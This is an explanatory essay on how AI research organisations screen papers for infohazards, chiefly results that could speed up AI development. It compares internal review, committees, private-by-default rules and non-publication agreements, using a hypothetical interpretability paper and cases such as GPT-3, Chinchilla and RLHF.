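# Infohazard policies for AI research: internal review, review committees and agreements not to publish

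## What is an infohazard in AI research, and how can it be screened?

An infohazard policy is a set of rules a research organisation uses to decide whether to publish a finding that could do harm if others knew it. Biologists face this choice with work on dangerous pathogens, and computer security researchers with unfixed software flaws. In AI, it also comes up for papers that look harmless, including safety papers, because a result about how a model works can also suggest how to build a better one. Organisations can screen papers with a quick internal check or a formal committee. They can also keep all results private unless someone makes the case for release, or agree with other organisations to hold back the same class of results.

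### What the word covers

"Infohazard" is short for "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk created when true information spreads, or could spread, and might do harm directly or enable someone to do harm. He set aside false information, which also causes harm. Most people now use the word for the information itself rather than the risk. Here, too, an infohazard is true information whose spread can cause harm.

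The definition covers both information that harms the person who learns it, such as a spoiler, and information that endangers other people, such as the genome of a lethal virus. *Can knowledge hurt you?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the second kind "external information hazards", which let someone cause harm more generally, through malice or incompetence. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used the word "exfohazard" for this kind, and some forums have adopted it, mostly for insights into making AI more capable. An engineer who reads about a cheaper way to train a model isn't harmed and probably benefits, so readers have no personal reason to avoid such results.

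Bostrom also sorted hazards by the form the information takes, which matters to anyone who hopes to publish only part of a result. A data hazard is detailed information, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard is a general idea that can be dangerous without the details. A well-prepared team may need only the idea of a fission bomb, and sometimes showing that something can be done is enough to start others working on it. An attention hazard arises when the facts are already public and drawing attention to the important ones causes harm.

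### Misuse and acceleration

A paper on AI can do harm if someone misuses its method for fraud, propaganda or attacks on computer systems. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 over "concerns about malicious applications". Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) wrote *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* in the aftermath, and the danger from openness that they discuss is misuse.

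The other danger is that publishing a capability advance lets every developer move a little faster. A capability advance is a result that makes AI systems more able, or lets developers reach a given ability with fewer resources. "Timelines" are estimates of how long it will take to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). A timeline-accelerating result is a capability advance that would make AGI arrive sooner. *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture, gives information that accelerates AGI timelines as its example of an infohazard.

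Calling faster AI progress a harm assumes that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, that finding out takes time, and that faster progress leaves less of it. Someone who thinks safety work will keep pace, or that the benefits of AI are worth hurrying for, won't regard a cheaper training method as a hazard. It is also hard to estimate how much sooner very capable AI could arrive because of one paper.

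Acceleration, the main subject here, is much harder to see than misuse. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that reviewers model the threat by asking whether malicious actors are aware of the capability, what skills and resources they would need, and whether the return would justify the effort. They also advise consulting outside specialists, such as misinformation experts for research on synthetic media. These questions assume an attacker, but with acceleration the people who use the result are ordinary engineers doing their jobs, some of whom may care a great deal about safety. There is no identifiable victim either, since any harm would fall on everyone, years later, mixed in with the effects of many other papers. A reviewer who asks who could abuse the result will therefore find nobody in particular and pass the paper.

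The argument about acceleration resembles a category in Bostrom's typology, the development hazard, which arises when progress in a field brings new capabilities with bad consequences, regardless of who one's rivals are. The match is inexact because the category also includes technologies that many people could abuse. Bostrom's discussion of weapons research is closer. If a country is far ahead of its enemies, and its secrets leak faster the further ahead it gets, new generations of weapons may fail to widen its lead and only speed both sides towards more destructive wars. The argument about acceleration is roughly the same, with AI developers in place of the two countries and journals in place of the leaks.

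### How safety research makes AI more capable

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Many people count it as safety research because it might reveal a dangerous tendency before the model acts on it. It has also helped people design models, and one case is well documented.

In 2022 Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI developer, published work on "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy whatever followed it. They argued that this kind of recall accounts for most of a model's ability to learn from the text in front of it. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) turned the finding into a test for the state space model, a rival to the standard transformer that handles long texts with less computation. Two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8% on recalling the item after a marker,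 while the transformer's attention mechanism scored 100%. The researchers inferred from these failures that the models lacked the ability to remember what follows a particular event and the ability to compare items across a text. They built a layer with both abilities, which scored 100% on the test and, on ordinary text, cut the gap with transformers from 3.4 points of perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) to 0.4.

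In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) added harder recall tasks to the set and used them to guide a new design, which matched a transformer's performance at 335 million parameters with 20% less training computation. That is a very small model by present standards, and the experiment doesn't show whether the saving would hold at a hundred or a thousand times the size. Still, the route from interpretability to training with less computation is clear enough. No reviewer could have found the 20% saving in the original work on induction heads, because other researchers achieved it later.

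A recent survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats the same route as a goal, since insights into how models learn can suggest constraints on their architecture and interventions during training. This seems right, and it means that overlap with capability research is to be expected, because someone who understands why a model works can better identify which parts of it are wasteful. Most interpretability papers probably don't lead to capability gains, which makes the exceptions easy to miss.

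### The sample paper

A hypothetical case will help compare the arrangements. While studying how a language model stores information, a safety group finds a change to training that cuts the compute needed for a given performance by 20%. The group writes a paper whose stated subject is interpretability and includes the training change as one of its results.

A developer who adopts the change can train the same model with four-fifths of the computation, or use the same amount as before and get the equivalent of 25% more (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). Unlike the work on induction heads, this sample paper contains the capability advance itself, so a reviewer could find it. A reviewer looking for misuse would miss it, because the change is no more useful to a spammer than to a hospital. It helps large AI developers most, because they spend the most on training.

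### Four arrangements for screening

Light-touch review is a quick internal check of every paper before it leaves the organisation. One or two colleagues flag papers that might contain capability advances and approve the rest.

A review committee is a standing body with named members and a written procedure. It may advise on whether to publish or make the decision itself. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a formal procedure for judging infohazards as part of a wider code for safety research.

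Under a private-by-default rule, results stay inside the organisation unless someone decides to release them, so someone has to argue for publication rather than against it. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy*, for instance, requires every secret or private project to have a document listing who knows about it.

A non-publication agreement is a promise among several researchers or organisations to withhold a defined class of results. Unlike the other arrangements, it can cover more than one organisation. It is also vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, in which any party can release a result alone, so the party most optimistic about release decides for everyone.

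The arrangements differ on five questions. The table gives the typical form of each, and real policies mix them.

| | Light-touch review | Review committee | Private by default | Non-publication agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A colleague or two, and a manager if they flag something | The members, or leaders on their advice | Whoever has authority to release | The parties together, when they define the class |
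| At what stage? | Finished draft | Draft, sometimes the project plan | From the start of the project | Before anyone has the result |
| By what test? | Is there a possible capability advance? | Do the risks of release outweigh the benefits? | Is there a good enough reason to release? | Does the result fall within the class? |
| Does the decision bind? | Usually not; a flag prompts a closer look | Depends on the committee's powers | Yes, for staff | As a promise, or as a contract if the parties sign one |
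| Who can check it? | Colleagues | Outsiders, if the committee publishes its decisions | Insiders with access | The other parties, with difficulty |

The stage at which research is screened matters. Whittlestone and Ovadya raise the possibility of assessing risk at the start of a project, much as ethics boards assess studies on human subjects before they begin. This would avoid the awkwardness of suppressing finished work. But they concede that early assessment is difficult because much AI research produces very general capabilities, and the sample paper shows how it could fail. The group set out to study storage, so a board would have found nothing to flag in its project plan.

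"Possible capability advance" is a low bar, so a reviewer needs some way to rank the papers that clear it. A reading guide by Nonlinear, an incubator for projects on the long-term future, relays a two-step test. The reviewer first considers potency, meaning how many people the information could affect, how strongly, and for how long. If potency is high, the reviewer then considers "counterfactual rarity", meaning how many others already have the information or soon will. Withholding makes most sense when both are high. The sample paper's potency is plausibly high, since the saving applies wherever developers train such models. Its rarity is hard to estimate because it depends on how close other teams are to reaching the same result independently, and those teams may not be publishing either.

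The weak point of any arrangement that relies on silence is that outsiders can't distinguish an organisation that withholds a result from one that never had it. A company that sells AI also has a commercial reason to keep a 20% saving to itself, whatever it believes about timelines. Bostrom warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and Whittlestone and Ovadya want established institutions partly so that labs can't use the risk of misuse as an excuse for hoarding their advances. Labs can also use the risk of accelerating AI progress as an excuse, and this is harder to refute because it involves no specific attacker whose threat outsiders could assess.

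### Between full release and silence

Any screening arrangement can allow options between full publication and secrecy. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues describe the problem for AI developers as deciding how widely to share findings, methods and models. An organisation can decide differently for each. Whittlestone and Ovadya separate the questions of what to release, when, and to whom. They also point out that researchers already make such choices for practical and commercial reasons, since few always publish a system that others can run. Navaie's code includes a four-level ladder of disclosure. Doing nothing is also an option, and Bostrom thought it the best response to many information hazards.

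With redaction, the safety group could publish its account of how the model stores information but leave out the change to training. This removes the data hazard but may leave the idea hazard, because a reader who understands the storage might work out the change unaided. If the group announced that it had withheld a method for cutting compute by 20%, it would make things worse, because every competitor would learn that such a method exists and roughly where to look. Bostrom made the general point that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable.

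An embargo is a delay of fixed length between finishing a paper and publishing it. In computer security, the delay gives the software maker time to repair a flaw, but a faster training method has no flaw to repair. A six-month embargo on such a method would give a safety group at most six months in which other developers don't have it, and less if another team publishes it first.

The group could also send the full paper to selected readers, perhaps a few other safety researchers who could build on the storage result. That keeps some of the scientific value, although each new reader might pass the method on or use it. The choice of readers is also contentious, and a researcher without connections is unlikely to be among them. One reason to start small, noted in a comment in Nonlinear's guide, is that an organisation can publish a secret later but can't make a published result secret again.

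## How much can one published result speed up AI development?

A published result speeds up AI development only if other developers use it sooner than they otherwise would have. A developer has to notice the paper, believe it, reproduce the result and build on it. Most papers probably fail at one of these steps.

The sample paper could fail to speed up AI development for several reasons. Engineers looking for cheaper training may never open a paper about interpretability. Those who do may doubt the 20% saving, because gains measured on small models often shrink on large ones, and teams are reluctant to risk an expensive training run on another group's claim. A convinced team still needs hardware and engineers to test the change, and the paper may leave out a setting that matters. The change may also conflict with methods the team already uses, or save computation that another method already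 saves.

### Who gains when a result is public?

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers whether openness speeds up AI progress at all. It distinguishes a general rule that pushes every developer to share from one developer's decision to share more. Under a general rule, firms would earn less from their ideas and might spend less on research, so progress could speed up or slow down. If only one lab shares more, the other labs keep most of their incentives and also get its ideas. Bostrom thought this would plausibly speed up progress, especially if the lab shared theory or "process innovations" (better ways of making something). The sample paper's training change is a process innovation.

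Even so, he expected a little more openness to have only a "modest influence" on the speed of AI development. He worried more that it would make the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them end up near the front. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build after the rest of a system is ready. A developer with a year's lead could build it and stay ahead, but one with a rival a few weeks behind would lose the lead by waiting. A published result could therefore do harm by helping trailing developers catch up, even if it didn't bring advanced AI any closer.

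Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing a result that could be misused helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill and resources to apply it. Defenders gain if a remedy exists and can spread easily. Disclosing software flaws tends to favour defenders, since a company can often write a fix within weeks and send it out over the internet. AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which are harder to fix. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't easily stop relying on voices to recognise each other. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

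Their analysis of attackers also applies to acceleration, with AI developers in place of attackers. They argue that publication helps most in a "Goldilocks zone", where people are capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it. The largest labs could apply the sample paper's training change at once, but they are also the most likely to have found it already. A university group can't afford training runs large enough for the change to save it much money. The companies in between, with large computing clusters and thinner research teams, would gain most. So publishing the sample paper would probably help other companies catch up with the leaders more than it would speed up the leaders, which is the effect that worried Bostrom.

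The analysis of defenders mostly doesn't apply to a faster training method, because there is no remedy to distribute against one. The closest thing to a defender is a safety researcher who could use the paper's account of how models store information, and a version of the paper without the training change would help that researcher almost as much. Shevlane and Dafoe set aside the wider structural risks of technology spreading and discuss unintended harm only in an appendix.

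They also advise researchers to ignore the argument that another group will soon publish the same thing, and to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is good advice for a rule that many labs will follow, since otherwise every lab could excuse itself by pointing to the others. But a lab can't use it to work out what it would achieve by staying silent alone, because that depends on how soon someone else finds the result.

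### GPT-3 and Chinchilla

The best-documented case is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) traces how similar models spread. Cottier spent about 500 hours on case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, using public sources and interviews or emails with about 30 experts. He recorded when each developer finished its model, what the training cost, how large the team was and what the developer published. Seven of the nine models were similar to GPT-3 in design and about as capable or more so.

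DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google's parent company, had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of the GPT-3 paper. The first successful deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, took until May 2022. Cottier found that the main obstacles were the cost of computing power and a shortage of engineers who had trained models of that size. Access to ideas and data was a much smaller obstacle, because developers had published most of the ideas, and data was comparatively cheap.

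Google and DeepMind already had the computers and the engineers, but in Cottier's view they lacked the insight that large language models were so useful and that making them bigger would pay off so predictably. Of the steps above, they were stuck at belief. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), Cottier guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up their work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. He couldn't tell how much of this came from the paper, from inside knowledge or from the excitement that followed, which grew most when people posted demonstrations on Twitter some time after the paper came out. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that colleagues there had started scaling up language models before GPT-3, and that GPT-3 had added "an organizational push".

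Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling laws behind it, another developer would have discovered one or the other in about six months, again with an interval of one to 18 months. Scaling laws are formulas for how performance improves with more computation, data and model size.

These figures are rough, informed guesses. For example, Cottier estimated that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. He averaged three estimates of roughly 25, 2 and 12 months. The first two fall outside the interval, and the third rests on one researcher's offhand comment. Cottier thought the interval should probably be wider.

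The details of a paper mattered too, though less. He estimated that publishing all the training settings for a model like GPT-3 saves someone copying it about 8% of the computing cost. He thought that if OpenAI had released its training code, the volunteer collective EleutherAI would have finished its own model two months sooner, and Meta would have saved two weeks. Even if an organisation keeps its model secret, others can publish the missing pieces, and these partial releases add up in what he calls a "diffusion cascade". For example, the chip company NVIDIA published code for training large models, and Meta, EleutherAI and others built on it.

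After GPT-3 had persuaded people that scale was worth paying for, the Chinchilla paper, which DeepMind published in 2022, showed them how to reduce the expense. It reported that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Cottier estimated that correcting the balance cuts the computation needed for a model like GPT-3 to about a third. A team that already trains large models can use this result without new hardware, just by changing the plan for its next training run. Cottier treated Chinchilla as a benchmark for results worth withholding. He guessed that there was a 20% chance that careful private discussions with leading labs would lead them to publish one fewer insight of that importance each year.

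Few published results speed up AI development much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) retrained old model designs with and without individual innovations, then extrapolated the results to 2023 levels of computing power. It attributed 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer replacing an older design, the LSTM. The Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the rest. The exact shares could be wrong because they are extrapolated from small experiments. If the pattern holds, withholding an average paper achieves almost nothing, but withholding the next transformer could matter a great deal. However, it is difficult for reviewers to tell which kind of result they have before anyone has scaled it up.

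### How results spread now

Developers published the training settings and architecture in every case Cottier studied. He expected the leading labs to become more closed, and papers from 2026 treat secrecy as normal in the industry. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a leading company may keep its gains through secret algorithms, its own data, or innovations that work only with its combination of models and hardware.

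*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tries to measure how much of the progress in efficiency stays inside the companies that make it. It attributes a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency over the period studied to improvements that developers shared, while the computation used at the frontier grew by a factor of nearly 5,000. The differences between developers were much larger than the shared gain, and some needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same ability. This gap suggests that results spread more slowly than people often assume, although some of it may reflect skill that no paper could pass on. The sample paper also looks fairly important by comparison with the shared gain, because on a logarithmic scale a 20% saving equals about a ninth of that gain (ln 1.25 ÷ ln 7.5 = 0.11).

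Results still become public in several ways. Some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and often publish a technical report on how they trained them. The report can be more useful to a rival developer than the model. Cottier ranked algorithmic insights first among the things whose publication could do harm, ahead of data, models, software tools and training code. A report can also accidentally reveal another company's secret if its writers independently discovered the same method.

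People also take results with them when they change jobs. Bostrom called the movement of staff and interns an important route for ideas, and a decision not to publish doesn't block it. An engineer can't memorise a trained model but can easily remember a change to training like the one in the sample paper.

Leaks are harder to study because the people involved rarely report them. Cottier suspected that information sometimes passes between peers at different labs. He noted that a press article seems to have described OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or early work on it, 11 months before the company announced it. A rumour can be useful even if it doesn't include the method. If doubt was the main thing holding Google and DeepMind back, a credible report that a rival's approach was working could have had much of the same effect as the GPT-3 paper.

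### What is a 20% saving worth in months?

Algorithmic efficiency, the amount of ability developers get from a given amount of computation, improves every year. We can therefore measure the sample paper's saving by how long ordinary progress would take to deliver it. The saving is a factor of 1.25, so if efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, ordinary progress would take 12 × ln(1.25) ÷ ln(*g*) months to match it. That is about 2.4 months if efficiency triples each year, and 1.5 months if it grows sixfold.

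Nobody knows *g* very well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six, from a study published in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) lists an estimate of three for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text, and estimates of 3.5 and 10 for the whole process of building a model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) includes a figure of 3.22, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. Researchers derived this figure from the falling price of running open-weight models that score equally well on a science test, after allowing for cheaper hardware, so it applies to running models rather than training them.

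Other methods give higher numbers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of a factor of six, but its range runs from one, which would mean no progress, to 50. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates the yearly fall in the computation needed to match an existing level of ability. That fall includes gains from training on the outputs of stronger models and from tuning models to do well on benchmarks, so the estimate probably overstates how fast the underlying methods improve.

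*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that agree, each implying that the computation needed halves every six to eight months. But one concerns training, another is a guess by the head of Anthropic, and the third comes from prices, so the agreement may be partly luck. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes existing estimates as "incredibly uncertain" and suggests that better data may account for most of the gains. If that is right, much of what the field calls algorithmic progress doesn't come from the kind of result a reviewer would flag.

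Developers are also increasing the computation used in the largest training runs, by about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If ability depends on computation multiplied by efficiency, and efficiency triples each year, the total grows 15-fold a year. The sample paper's saving then brings a given level of ability forward by only one month. The table shows both calculations.

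| Yearly growth in efficiency | Months of efficiency progress that a 20% saving equals | Months by which it brings a given ability forward, if computation also grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| 3-fold | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 6-fold | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 60-fold | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The right-hand column varies much less because fast growth in computation accounts for most of the progress when efficiency grows slowly. It therefore seems reasonable to estimate that the saving could bring a date forward by about a month if every leading developer adopted it at once and it worked as well for them as for the safety group.

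A saving measured on a small model could grow or vanish on a large one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses the possibility that the apparently steady flow of improvements really came from a few changes whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes an estimate that only a 2.6-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 was independent of scale. At that rate, a 20% saving that held at every scale would equal about two and a half years of scale-independent progress. Either the sample paper describes a rare find, or its saving will probably change on a frontier model.

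### Why withholding gains less than that

The month in the table is the difference between a world with the result and a world that never gets it. Withholding the result only keeps it from other developers until another team discovers it independently.

Suppose other developers would take six months to find the saving themselves, which is Cottier's central guess for GPT-3. The sample paper's 20% saving could take more or less time, since it attracts less attention than GPT-3 but also takes far less money to find. If the paper is withheld, the other developers train their models less efficiently for six months. Once they find the saving, they are where they would have been anyway from their next training runs onwards. Withholding the paper therefore doesn't change the date of a milestone such as AGI if it is two years away, but might delay it by about a month if it is four months away.

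If the milestone has a 10% chance of falling within those six months, the expected gain from withholding the result is about three days (10% of one month). The 2.4 months from the simpler calculation would give about a week. Both figures assume that nobody leaks the result and that every leading developer would otherwise have used it.

The exception is a result that leads to further results. If it is withheld, other developers lose the six months they would have spent building on the saving, and rediscovering the result doesn't give them that time back. Research on induction heads, for example, led to recall tests, and one team used another team's test as a guide to a new design.

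Training that needs less computation can also speed up research in general. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the saving applied to those experiments too, a lab could run up to 25% more of them, or six extra weeks' worth over six months. What it learned would remain useful after everyone else had the method. But a lab also needs good ideas and people to test them, so 25% more experiments would probably yield much less than 25% more progress.

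### Do small accelerations add up?

People who work on AI safety have debated this question using the case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano and others developed RLHF at OpenAI, partly as groundwork for harder safety problems, and the company later used it to train ChatGPT.

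Christiano (2023) defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. His "wild guess" was that his part in RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He argued that other developers would have turned to RLHF once it mattered commercially, and that simpler methods worked nearly as well. He also expected safety research to contribute little to overall progress, because few people do it and they aren't trying to make AI more capable.

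Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment. He pointed out that no other lab working mainly on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in the meantime, which made it harder to believe that someone else was about to do it. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded more because it was trained as a conversational assistant and was easy for many more people to use, and that the public would soon have discovered anyway how good language models had become.

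Habryka and Christiano turned out to disagree less than it had seemed once they compared numbers. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that as plausible and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks, mainly because he thought the new money would go more directly into building AGI and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Both estimates are little more than intuition. But Christiano estimated a larger effect from launching one product, which gave rivals no new method to copy, than from his own several years of research.

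The participants never settled how much RLHF itself had contributed. Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, that differed only modestly in head-to-head comparisons. Habryka later cited the erratic behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which one commenter suspected had been trained without RLHF. Another participant blamed poor training, since older models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves the way the Bing chatbot did.

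One critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work must have had no net effect. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that most work in science and engineering has its main effect this way. This seems right, and it is also a reason not to dismiss an acceleration just because someone else would have caused it later. His stronger defence was that the acceleration was small and the safety benefits were larger. He also doubted that slowing AI early gains much, because he expected faster progress later to make up for some of the delay, and expected most useful safety work to happen when dangerous systems are close.

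The case for taking small accelerations seriously is stronger for a policy than for a single paper. Suppose safety groups together find two results a year like the one in the sample paper, and each takes six months to rediscover. If the groups withhold all of them, other developers are missing one such result at any given time, on average, so they reach any milestone about a month late, even one ten years away. Withholding the sample paper alone would delay a milestone only if it came within about six months. A month is a generous estimate, because it assumes that the savings are real and don't overlap, and that no one leaks the results.

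## How does light-touch internal review work, and what does it miss?

In light-touch review, reviewers look quickly at every paper and spend longer on a few. Few organisations publish their procedure, but a typical one has three steps.

When a draft is nearly finished, the author answers questions about whether any result makes models more capable, or cheaper to train or run, and who would use it. A colleague then reads the answers, the abstract and the main results. If neither of them sees a possible capability advance, the author publishes the paper. If either does, someone senior reads the whole draft, talks to the author and decides whether to release it, cut part of it, delay it or send it to a committee.

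There is little published data on how long light-touch review takes. The closest data concerns NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which in 2020 required authors to write a statement about the broader impact of their work. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted a paper. The great majority spent less than two hours on the statement.

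A short internal form should take less time than that. Suppose the form takes an hour, the colleague's reading takes 45 minutes, and a senior review of a flagged paper takes four hours. An organisation that writes 40 papers a year and flags four would spend 86 hours on review, or about two working weeks for one person. Most papers would probably wait only a day or two.

### What safety organisations do

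An Anthropic researcher said in 2023 that the company considers releases case by case, weighing the expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up AI. The company doesn't treat any area of research as automatically safe to publish, and it has a formal infohazard review for difficult cases. The researcher didn't explain what makes a case difficult, and thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company regards as safe to publish.

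Later policy documents add little. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a section on publication and redactions, but it is part of the rules for Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. None of the policy's headings concerns research papers. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strict the review is or whether it has ever stopped a paper. An outside auditor could read the procedure and publish a verdict on it without revealing the details.

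Judging each release separately avoids the mistake of publishing everything a company calls safety research and withholding everything it calls capability research. RLHF would have passed under that rule because its developers regarded it as groundwork for safety, and the sample paper would have passed too.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behavior, has published more of its procedure. It calls its approach "differential publishing", which means choosing an audience for each project. Its first policy set three levels. Anyone can see a public project. All employees can see a private one, as can any outsiders the company chooses. Only selected individuals, inside or outside the company, can see a secret one. The director sets the level after consulting whoever proposed the project and sometimes a member of the security team. Staff reassess the risks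 at every stage and can widen the audience in small steps.

The policy also lists the benefits and risks of publishing that the company weighs. Publication speeds up research on testing and interpreting models, lets AI developers adopt the company's tools, and allows outsiders to criticise the work. But bad actors could exploit findings about dangerous capabilities, and a fundamental insight into how AI works could speed up progress without a proportional gain in safety.

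Apollo Research restated its approach in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Like Conjecture, it marks its projects secret, private or public. Every new project starts at the highest level of privacy, and anyone who wants to lower it has to make the case. The company also redacts sensitive information from what it publishes. Under its first policy, though, one person made the decision after only a conversation or two.

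### What reviewers can look for

An interpretability paper can help people who build more capable AI in several ways. It can contain an improvement, as the sample paper does, or give someone else an idea, as the work on induction heads did. It can also describe a tool that speeds up experiments, for example by letting engineers check whether a model has learned a particular concept while they are still adjusting it. A reviewer can find an improvement by reading the paper and can ask what a tool is good for, but can only guess what ideas other people will get from the result.

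The type of research is a rough guide to its risk. Foundational findings about how models learn are the most worrying because they can change how developers design or train models. Methods for detecting something inside a finished model usually carry less risk, and further examples of a known mechanism carry very little. Many techniques that make a model easier to interpret also make it perform slightly worse, so developers are unlikely to adopt them to make models faster or more capable.

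Reviewers can also ask whether a capability researcher could benefit from a result without learning anything about the model. An engineer could use the sample paper's training change this way, by copying the settings and ignoring the rest of the paper. An account of how a model stores information would help only someone who understood it.

A reviewer who finds some risk can suggest a smaller audience, from a few trusted researchers to the readers of a specialist forum, a preprint or a conference paper. These audiences can overlap, and a forum post that does well on social media can reach more people than a conference paper.

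An organisation's own record is a poor guide to the risk of its next paper. A few rare results cause most of the acceleration in AI research, so five minor papers that caused no trouble are little evidence that a major one would be safe to publish.

### Does interpretability research need special caution?

Some researchers think publishing interpretability research is unlikely to speed up capability research much, partly for the reasons Christiano gave about safety research in general: few people do it, and they aren't trying to make AI more capable. A published interpretability paper should help the small field of safety research much more, relative to its size, than the large field of capability research. Getting more performance out of training is hard even for the thousands of people who work on it full time, so an accidental advance is unlikely. Supporters of this view add that interpretability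 has produced very few capability gains so far.

That last claim is open to dispute. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several cases besides induction heads. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining a network's decisions to find a better image classifier, and more recently a discovery about "register tokens" improved another type of vision model. The list is part of a defence of interpretability against the charge that it has achieved little, so it may be generous, but it still suggests that the usual examples aren't the only ones.

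The main reply is that interpretability has done little for capabilities because it hasn't yet worked very well. If researchers understood a network well enough to write an equivalent program by hand, they would be much better able both to check it for deception and to improve it. If the two benefits grow together, the harmlessness of past papers isn't evidence that papers on better tools would be harmless too. The reply is plausible, but nobody has tools good enough to test it.

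The case against special caution seems right for a typical paper and is a good reason to keep the first review quick. But it depends on accidental advances being unlikely, so it no longer applies once the authors have measured one. Even some people who reject special caution for interpretability accept that authors should hesitate if they strongly suspect a result advances capabilities. Both sides should therefore want a closer look at the sample paper. They disagree about papers like the original one on induction heads, which a light-touch review would have passed whichever side the reviewer was on.

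### How well do authors judge their own work?

A light-touch review depends largely on the author's answers, and the NeurIPS statements give some idea of how reliable such answers are. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers accepted in 2020. The statements averaged 169 words. In about 10% of papers, the authors effectively declined to write one, for example by writing "not applicable", which the conference allowed for theoretical work. The rate was 24% in optimization, the field closest to the sample paper's training change, compared with 2% in applications.

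Authors also wrote more about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative" per statement, though they call this a crude measure.

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) closely read 300 of these statements. Efficiency was the most common type of impact, appearing in 30% of statements, ahead of bias at 24% and privacy at 19%. Authors generally presented it as a benefit that saves time, money or energy, and some didn't explain why it was good. A few mentioned drawbacks, such as cheaper surveillance.

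These authors had noticed that their methods made AI cheaper, but most of them counted it as good news. Safety researchers might not do the same, since NeurIPS hadn't asked about acceleration and many of its authors wouldn't consider faster progress a harm. Still, this suggests that an internal form should ask the factual question of whether any result saves computation, because an author asked about risks may honestly answer that there are none.

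OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had the longest statement, at 4,337 words. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these issues. Cottier later estimated a different kind of effect, the speed-up at rival labs. A team can put a lot of effort into assessing a paper and still concentrate on dangers other than this one.

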